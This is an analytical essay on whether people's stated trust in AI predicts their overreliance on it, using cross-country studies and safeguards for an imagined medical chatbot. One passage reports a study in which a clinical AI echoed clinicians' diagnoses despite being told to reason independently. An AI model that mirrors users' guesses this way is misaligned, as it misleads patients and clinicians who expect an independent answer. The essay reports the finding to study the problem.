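Mixing people who used different systems can distort the correlation further. If half the participants use a good chatbot and half a bad one, the first half will trust their chatbot more and rely on it more, even if trust predicts nothing among people who use the same chatbot. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, may be an example. Across all participants, trust had a correlation of .425 with following the AI's recommendations, but within three groups that received different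 kinds of explanation, the correlations were −.35, −.17 and −.35. Differences between the groups could produce this reversal, as in the invented case of the two countries. Unless the reversal is explained, neither the positive nor the negative correlations deserve much weight.

### Correcting for measurement error

Since random error weakens a correlation, researchers often correct for it. To do so they need each measurement's reliability, the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people. The standard correction is

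corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of trust × reliability of behaviour).

Trust questionnaires usually have high reliability. McGrath and colleagues' short scale reaches .97. Behaviour is harder to measure reliably, because a study may observe only a few decisions from each person, and any one of them can depend on a lucky guess or a misread question. If the reliability is .9 for trust and .5 for behaviour, then Patton's average of .15 becomes

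.15 / √(.9 × .5) = .22.

The .5 reliability for behaviour is an assumption. If it were .9, the corrected figure would be .17, and if it were .2, the figure would be .35. Researchers could measure the reliability instead by giving each person many questions and checking whether those who accept a lot of AI answers in one half also do so in the other.

The correction is fair for estimating how closely trust and reliance are related. It is less useful to the company, which will have patients' imperfect questionnaire scores and not their true levels of trust. If the company cares about what a patient does over hundreds of questions instead of a handful, it can correct for the error in behaviour alone, which gives a correlation of .21. Even then, a patient with an above-median trust score would show above-median reliance only about 57% of the time.

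Kopka and colleagues' figure of .35 is based on one decision per person, so it may underestimate how well trust would predict reliance over many decisions. But their scale asked about that one piece of advice, and nobody knows yet whether the same answers would predict how much people rely on later advice.

### The case for asking about trust

Stated trust can still help predict reliance. A questionnaire about a specific piece of advice predicted it far better than one about technology in general, and Yazan and colleagues found a substantial link between stated trust and accepting wrong answers using only four items about chatbots. The average correlation across 30 years of research on alarms and decision aids is low, but the correlation for a particular chatbot could still be useful if the questions are about that chatbot and people are free to ignore it.

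*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use generative AI, argues that how trust responds to evidence may be more informative than its level. A high or low trust score alone doesn't establish good judgement, which depends partly on whether people adjust their trust when they see how the system performs. The company could ask patients to rate their trust in several of the chatbot's answers, some right and some wrong. Two patients might give the chatbot the same rating at first, but one who then gives a 6 to both right and wrong answers is at more risk than one who gives 6 to the right answers and 3 to the wrong ones.

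Researchers can also ask people how they used AI. Hou and colleagues developed a questionnaire that distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use of generative AI in problem solving. Its questions relate more directly to behaviour than a trust rating does, but people who use AI thoughtlessly may not realise it.

A pilot study is the best way to find out whether patients' stated trust in the medical chatbot predicts their reliance on it. Before showing patients any answers, the company would ask how much they trust the chatbot and how confident they are in their own judgement. It would then count how many wrong answers each patient accepts, and correct those answers afterwards. The company would need about 60 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .35, and about 350 for a correlation of .15. It should also consider whether a correlation as weak as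 .15 is worth acting on.

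## Whether countries that report more trust overrely more

Suppose the pilot study shows that, in both Spain and Malaysia, patients who trust the medical chatbot more also accept more of its wrong answers. The company still wouldn't know which country's patients accept more wrong answers. That depends on how the two countries differ, and the few experiments that compare people's use of AI across countries give little guidance.

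### Why a relation between people can reverse between countries

In the earlier example of two invented countries, within each country the people who trusted AI more also overrelied on it more, yet the more trusting country overrelied less. An example with three invented countries shows how the pattern within countries and the pattern between them can hide each other. In each country, the more trusting half of the population scores 20 points higher than the less trusting half on a 0-to-100 trust scale.

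| Country | Average trust | Wrong answers accepted by the less trusting half | Wrong answers accepted by the more trusting half | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 45 | 38% | 48% | 43% |
| B | 55 | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| C | 65 | 22% | 32% | 27% |

Within each country, people who report one more point of trust accept wrong answers 0.5 percentage points more often, on average. But in countries where average trust is one point higher, people accept them 0.8 percentage points less often. An analyst who pools the data and ignores country may conclude that trust has nothing to do with accepting errors, because the two patterns nearly cancel out (the slope is −0.02).

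This can happen because the reasons one Spaniard is more trusting than another may differ from the reasons Malaysians are more trusting than Spaniards. Individuals within a country differ in temperament and in their last experience with a chatbot. Countries also differ in how well chatbots handle the local language and in how far away the nearest doctor is. People in country C may trust chatbots because they have used good ones for years, and in that time they may also have learned to recognise mistakes.

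Trust and overreliance can also be more strongly related across countries than among people within a country. Where doctors are scarce, nearly everyone may be willing to rely on a chatbot and unable to check its answers. Average trust and overreliance would then both be high, even if people in that country who trusted the chatbot more were no more likely to overrely on it.

The ecological fallacy is treating a relation between groups as a relation between people. The company would be making the reverse mistake by assuming that a relation found among people also holds between countries.

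### Simulated drones in three countries

*Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) compared 120 students from each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. Each student supervised five simulated drones in two ten-minute sessions, identifying targets while keeping the drones away from each other and from danger zones. In most groups, software warned of collisions, and 10% of its alerts were false.

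The researchers randomly assigned students to different versions of the software. In one version, it responded to an alert by proposing a new route, which the student could accept with a button without seeing the route or the danger it was meant to avoid. Another version made the same proposals but also marked the danger on the map. (The other two versions made no proposals.)

Patton's table of trust and dependence includes correlations of .27, .17 and .44 from this experiment. They belong to the three countries, and all come from the version that hid the danger:

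| Country | General trust in automation before the task | Correlation between trust and accepting routes | Average number of routes accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Highest | .27 | 5.5 (US and Turkey together) |
| Taiwan | Middle | .17 | 11.3 |
| Turkey | Lowest | .44 | 5.5 (US and Turkey together) |

Patton lists 120 people for each correlation, but only a quarter of the students in each country used this version. The published p-values match 60 observations per country, from 30 students with two sessions each. Patton's table also includes the correlations for all three countries together, which were .30 when the danger was hidden and .09 when it was marked. It lists 360 people for each of these instead of 90. If we correct the sample sizes and count each of these students once, the weighted average for the whole table falls from about .16 to .11.

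The samples in Chien and colleagues' study are too small to support their conclusion that trust influenced use strongly in Turkey, moderately in the United States, and not at all in Taiwan. Even if we treat the 60 observations as 60 different people, the 95% interval for Taiwan runs from about −.09 to .41, and the gap between Taiwan and Turkey could be due to chance (p ≈ .11).

The averages matter more to the chatbot company. Americans reported the most general trust, but the Taiwanese accepted about twice as many routes as the Americans and Turks did, a gap the trust scores did not predict. The gap largely disappeared when the software marked the danger on the map. The Americans and Turks then accepted 13.2 routes, more than twice as many as without the marking, and the countries no longer differed significantly.

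Chien and colleagues had expected the Taiwanese to accept more, because they thought people in societies with stable hierarchies defer to a source that seems authoritative. That may be right, but they acknowledge that differences between the samples could explain the results. Each country's students came from a single university. The Americans studied information science while the others studied business, and the Taiwanese used computers for about 31 hours a week, compared with 18 for the Turks.

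The experiment also provides little evidence about overreliance. The route planner itself made no mistakes, so a student who accepted every proposal would have avoided all conflicts between drones, with only a few unnecessary detours. The students' more common mistake was rejecting good routes. When the danger was hidden, the Turkish students' drones spent more time dangerously close together than the other students' drones did.

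In a later set of experiments on advice, *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) also looked at relations within regions. They asked people to do tasks such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm, then showed them advice labelled as coming from either an AI or other people and let them revise their answers. Participants also said whether they thought an AI or the average person would do better.

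In the United States, a one-standard-deviation increase in belief in the adviser's superiority raised the odds of revising an answer by about 28%. The figure was 24% among roughly 200 people in the United Kingdom and 11% among roughly 200 in Asia, where it was not statistically significant. These results suggest that beliefs about AI may matter less in some regions than in others, but they don't show whether regions with more faith in AI accept more of its errors. The Asian sample also combines countries that may differ widely, such as Japan and Malaysia.

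### The same people in two languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) compares languages rather than countries. It reports that Japanese-language participants had 1.5 times the overreliance risk of English-language participants. Japan ranks next to last in the Melbourne/KPMG trust ranking, so a similar result in a comparison of countries would be an exception to the idea that trust predicts overreliance.

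The participants were 45 people who spoke both English and Japanese, 45 who spoke English and French, and 45 who spoke English and German. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", with 30 in English and 30 in their other language. Each question came with only the opening words of a language model's reply, such as "I think it's…". The participant then chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer.

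Separately, the researchers gave language models thousands of exam questions in each language and asked them to express how sure they were. They then calculated

overreliance risk = share of confident replies that people rely on × share of confident replies that are wrong.

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the results were:

| Language | Confident replies that people relied on | Confident replies that were wrong | Risk |
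| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The Japanese risk is 1.57 times the English one. People relied on confident replies 1.19 times as often in Japanese, and the model's confident replies were wrong 1.32 times as often, so the model contributed more to the gap than the people did. In French and German, people relied on confident replies less than in English, and the risk was still higher. With Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, the Japanese risk was 2.2 times the English one, although the human half of the calculation was exactly the same. (Newer models will have different error rates, so the company would need to measure its own.)

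It is tempting to put this beside Japan's low trust score and conclude that the Japanese distrust AI but overrely on it anyway. The comparison can't show that, for several reasons:

- The participants were bilingual people from Prolific, while the trust score comes from about 1,000 people on online panels in Japan.
- The survey asked how willing people were to depend on AI. The experiment asked them to choose between a model's reply and looking something up, and didn't relate that choice to a trust score.
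- Nobody in the experiment accepted a wrong answer, because people saw only the opening words. The calculation assumes that they would rely on confident replies equally often whether these were right or wrong.
- People's choices came from geography questions and the model's errors from exam questions.
- The risk applies only to confidently worded replies, and GPT-4o worded most of its Japanese answers tentatively.

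The experiment does show that the language of an answer can affect how much people rely on it. Rathi and colleagues found that people relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones, even when the replies expressed uncertainty. Japanese speakers use phrases like "I think" more routinely, so readers may take them less seriously as a warning. A Malaysian patient might likewise respond differently to the same chatbot in Malay and in English, even if her general trust in AI stayed the same.

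### Writing with AI in Japan, India and the United States

Two writing experiments compare how much AI text people use. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked employed adults in Japan and the United States to write three emails to their boss, such as a request for leave at short notice. For two of the emails, they could press a button to get an AI draft, then edit or ignore it. One draft was direct and the other was indirect and apologetic.

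More Japanese participants (96.6%) than Americans (64.0%) asked for both drafts. But the Americans who asked for both changed them less. About 94% of the words in their final emails came from the draft, compared with 87% to 90% for the Japanese. Which group relied more on AI therefore depends on whether we measure how many people asked for drafts or how much of the drafts they kept.

We can combine the two by counting everyone who didn't ask for both drafts as having used no AI text. The average share is then about 60% for the Americans and 86% for the Japanese. Both figures are slightly too low, because some people counted as zero asked for one draft. The measure may not be equally good in both languages, because the share depends on how the researchers divided the text, and Japanese has no spaces between words.

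The style of the draft also mattered in Japan, where people kept more of the indirect draft than of the direct one. The Americans kept about the same amount of both. A Japanese employee may edit a blunt email because it could offend her boss, regardless of how much she trusts AI.

Sakai and colleagues suggest that attitudes may explain why fewer Americans asked for drafts. In a Pew survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 28% of Japanese. But the Melbourne/KPMG trust ranking puts the United States 19 places above Japan, which would lead us to expect more Americans than Japanese to ask for drafts. With only two countries, a measure unrelated to reliance still has an even chance of ranking them correctly, so this experiment is weak evidence for or against either survey as a predictor of reliance.

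In the older study, people in the more trusting country used more AI text. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had people in India and the United States write short English texts about subjects such as their favourite food. Of these, 36 Indians and 29 Americans saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. AI text made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average task, and Americans accepted 19%.

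The Indian participants' greater reliance on AI suggestions fits the idea that people in more trusting countries rely more on AI, since India ranks near the top for trust in AI. But most of them were probably writing in a second language, which would make suggestions more useful to them. The published p-value also overstates the evidence, because the reported statistics match a test that treated each person's four essays as if four different people had written them.

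Neither experiment measures overreliance, because a draft email or a suggested phrase isn't right or wrong the way a dose is. The closest thing to an error is a suggestion that doesn't fit the writer. For example, GPT-4o often suggested pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite festival. Indians edited or deleted accepted suggestions in slightly more of their tasks than Americans did (63.5% against 59.4%).

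### What employees say about checking AI output

The Melbourne/KPMG survey asked employees how often they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. Gillespie and colleagues report that two in three had done so, 24% rarely and 42% at least sometimes. The question measures unchecked reliance, which is not always overreliance because unchecked output is often correct.

In the workplace chapter, the share of employees who trust AI at work ranges from 31% in Japan to 81% in India and Nigeria, averaging 45% in advanced economies and 63% in emerging ones. The chapter reports unchecked reliance only for employees in all countries combined. The team could calculate it for each country from its data, which might show whether employees in more trusting countries check AI output less.

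A correlation between countries' average trust in AI and how often their people say they skip checking its output would be hard to interpret. A national habit of giving high answers would raise both. If this habit accounts for 30% of the variance between countries on each question, the country averages will correlate at about .30 even if trust and checking are unrelated. People may also differ in how readily they admit to careless work.

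Another problem is that answers to the survey's frequency question may depend on how much someone uses AI. An employee who uses AI 500 times a year and fails to check its output 25 times may answer "sometimes", while one who uses it ten times and fails to check five times may answer "rarely", despite skipping the check ten times as often per use. Employees in emerging economies have more occasions to remember, since 72% of them use AI regularly, compared with 49% in advanced economies.

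The survey contains a hint that such effects matter. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report careless or inappropriate use (63% against 46%) and to say that they regularly examine AI output critically (53% against 40%). Trained employees may choose higher frequencies whatever the question. People who use AI for many different tasks could also do both, but the difference in careless use remained after the researchers adjusted for how often people used AI.

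Gillespie and colleagues also modeled what predicts critical engagement, which includes checking that AI output is accurate. Employees with more trust in AI at work engaged less critically (a coefficient of −.24). A habit of giving high answers would tend to make people report both more trust and more critical engagement, so this result is better evidence than a simple correlation between trust and unchecked use would be.

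But the model compares people with the same AI literacy and reported benefits from AI. More trusting employees also report more of both, and both go with more checking. If the coefficients are standardised, these indirect links add roughly .2 to .3, which cancels out the −.24. The unadjusted trust scores in a ranking may therefore be almost unrelated to checking. The model also pools employees from many countries, so, like the single file in the invented case, it may mix a relation between people with a different one between countries.

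### How little a few countries can settle

Imagine that someone does measure overreliance properly in 12 countries, the number in which Cvetkovic and colleagues measured trust, and finds that it correlates at .5 with average trust. To find the margin of error, statisticians convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which is 0.549 here. They add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of countries, and convert the results back. With 12 countries, that gives 0.549 ± 0.653, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −.10 to .83. The true relation could be very strong, or there could be none.

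| Number of countries | 95% interval around a correlation of .5 |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | −.68 to .96 |
| 12 | −.10 to .83 |
| 25 | .13 to .75 |
| 47 | .25 to .69 |

With three countries, as in the drone experiment, the formula would divide by zero. Three countries can be ranked in six ways, so their rankings by trust and by overreliance would match by chance one time in six.

Surveying more people in each country makes the averages more precise but doesn't add countries. An experiment with 10,000 people in each of 12 countries would still give an interval of −.10 to .83. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the formula treats countries as independent. Neighbouring countries often share languages, media and school traditions, so adding Austria to a study that already includes Germany gives less new information than adding Kenya.

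A study would need about 29 countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .5, and about 85 countries if the true correlation were .3.

### A study that would answer the question

A convincing study would need about 30 countries and the following features:

1. **A trust scale that passes the scalar test.** People would answer it some days before the experiment.
2. **The same errors everywhere.** In each language, participants would see the same 25 answers from a chatbot, five of them wrong in the same way. Another group would answer without the chatbot, as a baseline.
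3. **Known accuracy in each language.** The experiment fixes how often the chatbot is wrong, which isolates what people do. To estimate how many errors patients would really accept, researchers would also have to measure how often the actual product is wrong in each language, on the same kind of question.
4. **Some separation of language from country.** Spanish speakers in Spain, Mexico and Argentina could read identical answers, and bilingual Malaysians could get Malay or English at random.

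The researchers would then fit a multilevel model, which estimates the relation between people and the relation between countries at the same time:

log-odds of accepting a wrong answer = a + w × (person's trust − country's average trust) + b × country's average trust + country effect + question effect

Here a is a constant. The coefficient w is the relation within countries, which the company needs if it wants to warn individual patients. The coefficient b is the relation between countries, which the company needs if it wants to choose a country from a ranking. The country effect covers whatever else makes people in a country accept more errors, and the question effect accounts for some errors being easier to spot than others. It would be better to let the question effect vary by country too, since an error about malaria may be obvious in Nigeria but not in Finland. In the invented case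 at the start, w would be positive and b negative.

About 200 people per country would be enough to measure overreliance. If the share of wrong answers each person accepts has a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across people, the average for 200 people has a standard error of 2.3 points. A ten-point difference between two countries would then be easy to detect, and any remaining budget would be better spent on adding countries.

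*The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, by Chien, Lewis and colleagues, describes the closest existing design, which is the other half of the drone experiment. When a drone reached its destination, software drew a box around a suspected target and coloured the border red, yellow or green according to how likely the box was to contain a target. The researchers set red and green to be right 80% of the time, and yellow to be right either 80% or 20% of the time, depending on the condition. Before deciding whether to attack, students could click a button and wait three seconds for a sharper picture. The software recorded whether they checked, and after each decision they learned whether it was correct.

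This study has several of the features on the list. The researchers set the same known error rates in all three countries and observed whether students checked, instead of asking them. The team had also developed its trust questionnaire for use in different countries. *Cross-Country Validation of a Cultural Scale in Measuring Trust in Automation* (Chien and Lewis, 2015) reports that the questionnaire measured trust reliably in American, German, Taiwanese and Turkish samples, though reliability alone would not justify comparing averages. The study's main limitations are that three countries are too few and that the students learned the right answer within seconds, whereas a patient may never learn it.

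Adding such an experiment to an existing survey would be much cheaper than running a new one. The Melbourne/KPMG team already surveys about 1,000 people online in each of 47 countries. It could ask 200 of them in each country to answer 25 questions with a chatbot's help, and test its trust scale for invariance across countries. With 47 countries, a correlation of .5 between average trust and overreliance would have a 95% confidence interval of .25 to .69.

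## What the evidence means for deployment safeguards

The company with the medical chatbot has to launch before anyone runs a 30-country study. If it can afford extra warnings, checks or review by a doctor in only some markets, a trust ranking would be a poor way to choose them, because the harm depends on how often the chatbot is wrong as well as on how people respond.

### Counting accepted errors

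For each market, the company needs to estimate

wrong outputs accepted = outputs × error rate × share of wrong outputs accepted.

In this invented example, the chatbot makes more mistakes in the language of the low-trust market:

| | High-trust market | Low-trust market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 12% |
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 120 |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted | 40% | 35% |
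| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 | 42 |

People in the low-trust market are slightly more careful, but they accept twice as many errors as people in the high-trust market. A company that added warnings only where trust is high would miss the market where people accept more errors.

Reducing the system's error rate may be a better fix than adding a warning. If engineers cut the error rate in the low-trust market to 5%, people there would accept about 18 errors. A warning would have to cut the share of wrong outputs accepted from 35% to 15% to do as well.

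Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that 4 of the 20 accepted errors in the high-trust market are dangerous doses, compared with 2 of the 42 in the low-trust market, and that a dangerous dose does as much harm as 50 minor errors. The total harm is then equivalent to 216 minor errors in the high-trust market and 140 in the low-trust market, even though the high-trust market has fewer accepted errors. The company should do this calculation separately for each kind of error, since people may accept wrong doses more or less readily than wrong diet tips.

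Safeguards can also make people reject right answers. Suppose a warning lowers acceptance of all answers, right or wrong, by 10 percentage points in both markets. Per 1,000 answers in the low-trust market, people accept 12 fewer wrong ones and reject 88 more right ones. The warning is worthwhile there if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In the high-trust market, people accept 5 fewer wrong answers and reject 95 more right ones, so accepting a wrong answer has to do more than 19 times as much harm. A warning with the same effect on behaviour can therefore be worthwhile in one country but not in another.

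### What safeguards do to trust and to behaviour

A warning can make people warier without changing what they do. A questionnaire about wariness is easy to run, but it isn't enough to show whether the warning changed their behavior.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that breaks a language model's answers about research papers into separate claims. It marks which claims the papers support and what the answer leaves out. They asked 26 scientists and engineers at NASA to edit two AI drafts about Mars missions, one with this interface and one with ordinary source citations.

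Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested risk messages on 500 American adults. The control group saw example chats about health with only a line underneath saying that AI can make mistakes. The other groups first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question.

In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues tested a different kind of safeguard. They showed people one AI verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical details, hoping that people would become suspicious when the two conflicted.

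| Safeguard | Effect on trust | Effect on behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims matched to evidence (Martin-Boyle and colleagues) | Fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7 | Share of the AI's wording that people kept: 0.73 without, 0.75 with (not significant) |
| Risk cards (Zhou and colleagues) | 3.13 without, 2.73 with, out of 5 | Not measured |
| Advice split into parts (Mishra and colleagues) | No comparison published | Right advice accepted rose from 69.8% to 74.7%, wrong advice accepted from 58.1% to 64.2% |

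The PaperTrail result is weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same. If each person's two reliance scores correlate at .5, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.08 to a rise of 0.12, so the interface may have reduced reliance a little. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because they had rushed through without touching the interface, as some users of a real product would.

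The measure is also a poor indicator of overreliance. Someone who deletes the one false sentence in a draft has done the right thing, but her score will hardly change. Nobody graded the edited texts, so we don't know whether PaperTrail helped people remove errors.

Participants had about 20 minutes per draft, and many complained that the system was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The time limit is a limitation of the study, as Martin-Boyle and colleagues note, but people with deadlines are also the most likely to use a chatbot, so a safeguard that works only for people with plenty of time won't protect many patients.

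In the study of risk cards, cards about health lowered trust more than cards about AI in general. Explaining how language models produce errors made no clear difference. The cards didn't make people more confident about when to use AI for health questions (3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 in the control group). Many people wrote in their comments that they would verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

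Some of the measured fall in trust may have occurred because participants who had just read cards about AI failures guessed what the researchers expected them to say, while the control group read no cards. But the cards also made people less comfortable using a chatbot for medical questions, relative to searching the web. That helps patients only if searching gives them better information than the chatbot would have.

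A warning does more harm than good if it lowers trust in a chatbot without reducing how often people accept its errors. Some people stop using the chatbot, even for questions it answers well, and those who keep using it accept as many wrong answers as before.

Warnings can work, however. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three safeguards for people answering difficult questions with a language model's help. On questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen improved appropriate reliance without slowing people down significantly. It didn't have this benefit on the study's other task, so the company can't assume it would work for questions about rashes and doses.

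### More information can make errors more persuasive

Splitting the advice into parts changed behaviour mainly by making people follow the AI more. For every 1,000 pieces of advice, 750 of them correct, people accepted about 37 more correct pieces and 15 more wrong ones. Splitting the advice therefore did more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice.

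Showing both verdicts made a difference only for cars where they agreed, cutting the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25%. Agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. The company should be careful with features like "our second AI agrees", at least until it knows how often the two AIs are wrong together.

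*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to the exact line of a medicine leaflet might make checking easy enough, but three paragraphs on how the chatbot reached its answer probably wouldn't.

The effect of an explanation can also depend on who reads it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of explanation on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. They found that explanations could increase overreliance among the public. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu warns that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Even if a safeguard works for a company's own doctors, the company still needs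 to test it with patients.

### Making people answer first

Another option is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people before they accept advice automatically. According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing functions work more reliably than explanations when people make a single decision. But three of them did not reduce bias in an experiment where 373 people used AI recommendations to judge the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

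People who answer first may become too attached to their answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already assessed an image were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted them, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. They dropped a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one only about 7% of the time. *First Impressions* (2026) reports a similar pattern among shoppers. Those who read an AI summary after customer reviews often didn't revise their opinion at all, while those who saw the summary first agreed with it more. People who don't revise their opinions avoid being misled by wrong advice, but they also don't benefit from good advice.

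Answering first also takes time. Suppose it adds 30 seconds per question and makes people 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer. In the low-trust market from the example, patients would spend an extra 8.3 hours on 1,000 questions and accept 12 fewer errors, which is about 42 minutes per error prevented. In the high-trust market, it would take 100 minutes to prevent each error. Either might be worthwhile to catch a wrong dose of insulin, but not a wrong answer about which sunscreen to buy. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off in earlier research, where stricter forcing functions led to better decisions but people found them less usable. The company could ask patients to answer first only when their questions are about medicines or emergencies.

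If the chatbot can see the patient's answer, it may also repeat it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose cases with an AI system that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that the AI often echoed the clinicians when it went second, although it was instructed to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its answer included all three of the clinician's first diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second, and 3% when it went first. A patient who types "I think it's just an allergy" may therefore get her own guess back in medical terms. The simplest fix is to have the model produce its answer before it receives hers.

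*Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further and proposes not showing people the AI's advice. The person and the AI answer separately, and a rule combines the two answers. This could suit a clinic where a nurse and the chatbot both sort patients by urgency, but it won't suit someone at home who wants to know what to do about a fever.

### Review by a doctor

The company could instead have doctors check answers before patients see them, but doctors overrely too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But even after answering correctly on their own, physicians switched to the wrong answer 35% of the time when the model was wrong.

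Citations made a large difference. When the model's answer came with a citation that supported it, physicians who had been wrong adopted right advice in 77% of cases, compared with 34% otherwise. Physicians who had been right also gave in to wrong advice in 65% of cases, compared with 8%. (The researchers sorted answers by whether their citations supported them instead of adding citations at random, so other differences between the answers may explain part of this.)

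Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Real products should be wrong less often, so a hospital can't use these figures to predict how many AI errors its own radiologists will miss.

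Suppose doctors review all 1,000 answers in the low-trust market and catch 60% of the 120 errors. The remaining 48 reach patients, who accept about 17 of them if they behave as before. But patients who know that a doctor has checked the answers may accept more. If they accept 60% of the remaining errors, that is about 29, still fewer than the 42 accepted without review, but a reduction of about 13 instead of 25.

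Reviewers also need an easy way to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer wrong labels when correcting them took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The company can't do much about its doctors' attitudes, but it can make rejecting an answer as quick as approving one.

### What the EU AI Act requires

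Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of this tendency, interpret the output correctly and override it.

The article neither limits how many wrong outputs people may accept nor prescribes a way to count them. Awareness is also a weak requirement. The NASA researchers who used PaperTrail trusted the model less but didn't clearly edit its text more. A hospital that trains its staff about automation bias could get the same result.

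The Act leaves much of the detail to European technical standards. The company should check whether a standard requires a test with outputs known to be wrong, or only training and documentation, before it treats compliance as evidence that people will catch errors.

Article 14 is about people whose job is to oversee a system, such as clinic staff, and fits a patient alone with a chatbot less well. It would also apply to the company's product in Spain but not in Malaysia. To protect patients in both countries, the company will have to set its own limit for accepted errors.

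### Testing a safeguard in each market

The company can get the numbers it needs from a pilot in each language:

1. Have doctors grade a random sample of the chatbot's real answers and sort the errors by how much harm they could do.
2. Build a test that mixes right answers with some of those errors.
3. Assign people at random to the chatbot as it is or to a version with one of the safeguards.
4. Count the wrong answers they accept and the right answers they reject.
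5. Choose the safeguard that prevents the most harm, after subtracting the harm from right answers rejected and allowing for the time it takes.
6. Repeat the relevant parts when the model changes.

The first step requires grading many answers. If doctors grade 200 answers and find 5% wrong, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 8%, so the estimated number of accepted errors could also vary fourfold. With 1,000 answers, the range for the error rate is about 3.6% to 6.4%.

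The test should use errors that the chatbot makes in that language. An engineer who invents errors may make them too obvious, and translating English errors into Malay would miss the mistakes that occur only in Malay. The test should also begin with a run of right answers, as the radiology experiment did, because patients will usually have seen the chatbot answer correctly before it makes a mistake. The company should plant errors only in answers for fictional patients, never in a real patient's care, and should correct every error before participants leave.

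Testing about 170 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in the share of wrong answers people accept, assuming a standard deviation of 33 points between people, as in the earlier calculation. A pilot that tests the plain chatbot and two safeguards in two languages would need six groups of this size, or about 1,000 people.

Asking participants for their own answer first would spoil the comparison, because it is itself a safeguard. *Beyond AI advice* describes an alternative that uses a separate group without AI:

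acceptance = (share who disagree with the AI's answer without seeing it − share who disagree after seeing it) / share who disagree without seeing it

If 80% of people without the chatbot disagree with its wrong answer, and 52% of people who have seen the answer disagree with it, the acceptance rate is (80 − 52)/80, or 35%. This is the share of people who accept the wrong answer after seeing it, among those who would otherwise have avoided the error. Wrong outputs accepted should be measured by the total share of people who end up with the wrong answer, which is 48%.

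Participants' incentives also matter. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, AI advice lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points when participants had nothing at stake and by about 13 when they had money at stake. A pilot that pays everyone a flat fee may therefore exaggerate how many errors patients would accept. It could also overstate a safeguard's benefit if the safeguard works partly by getting people who weren't trying to make an effort.

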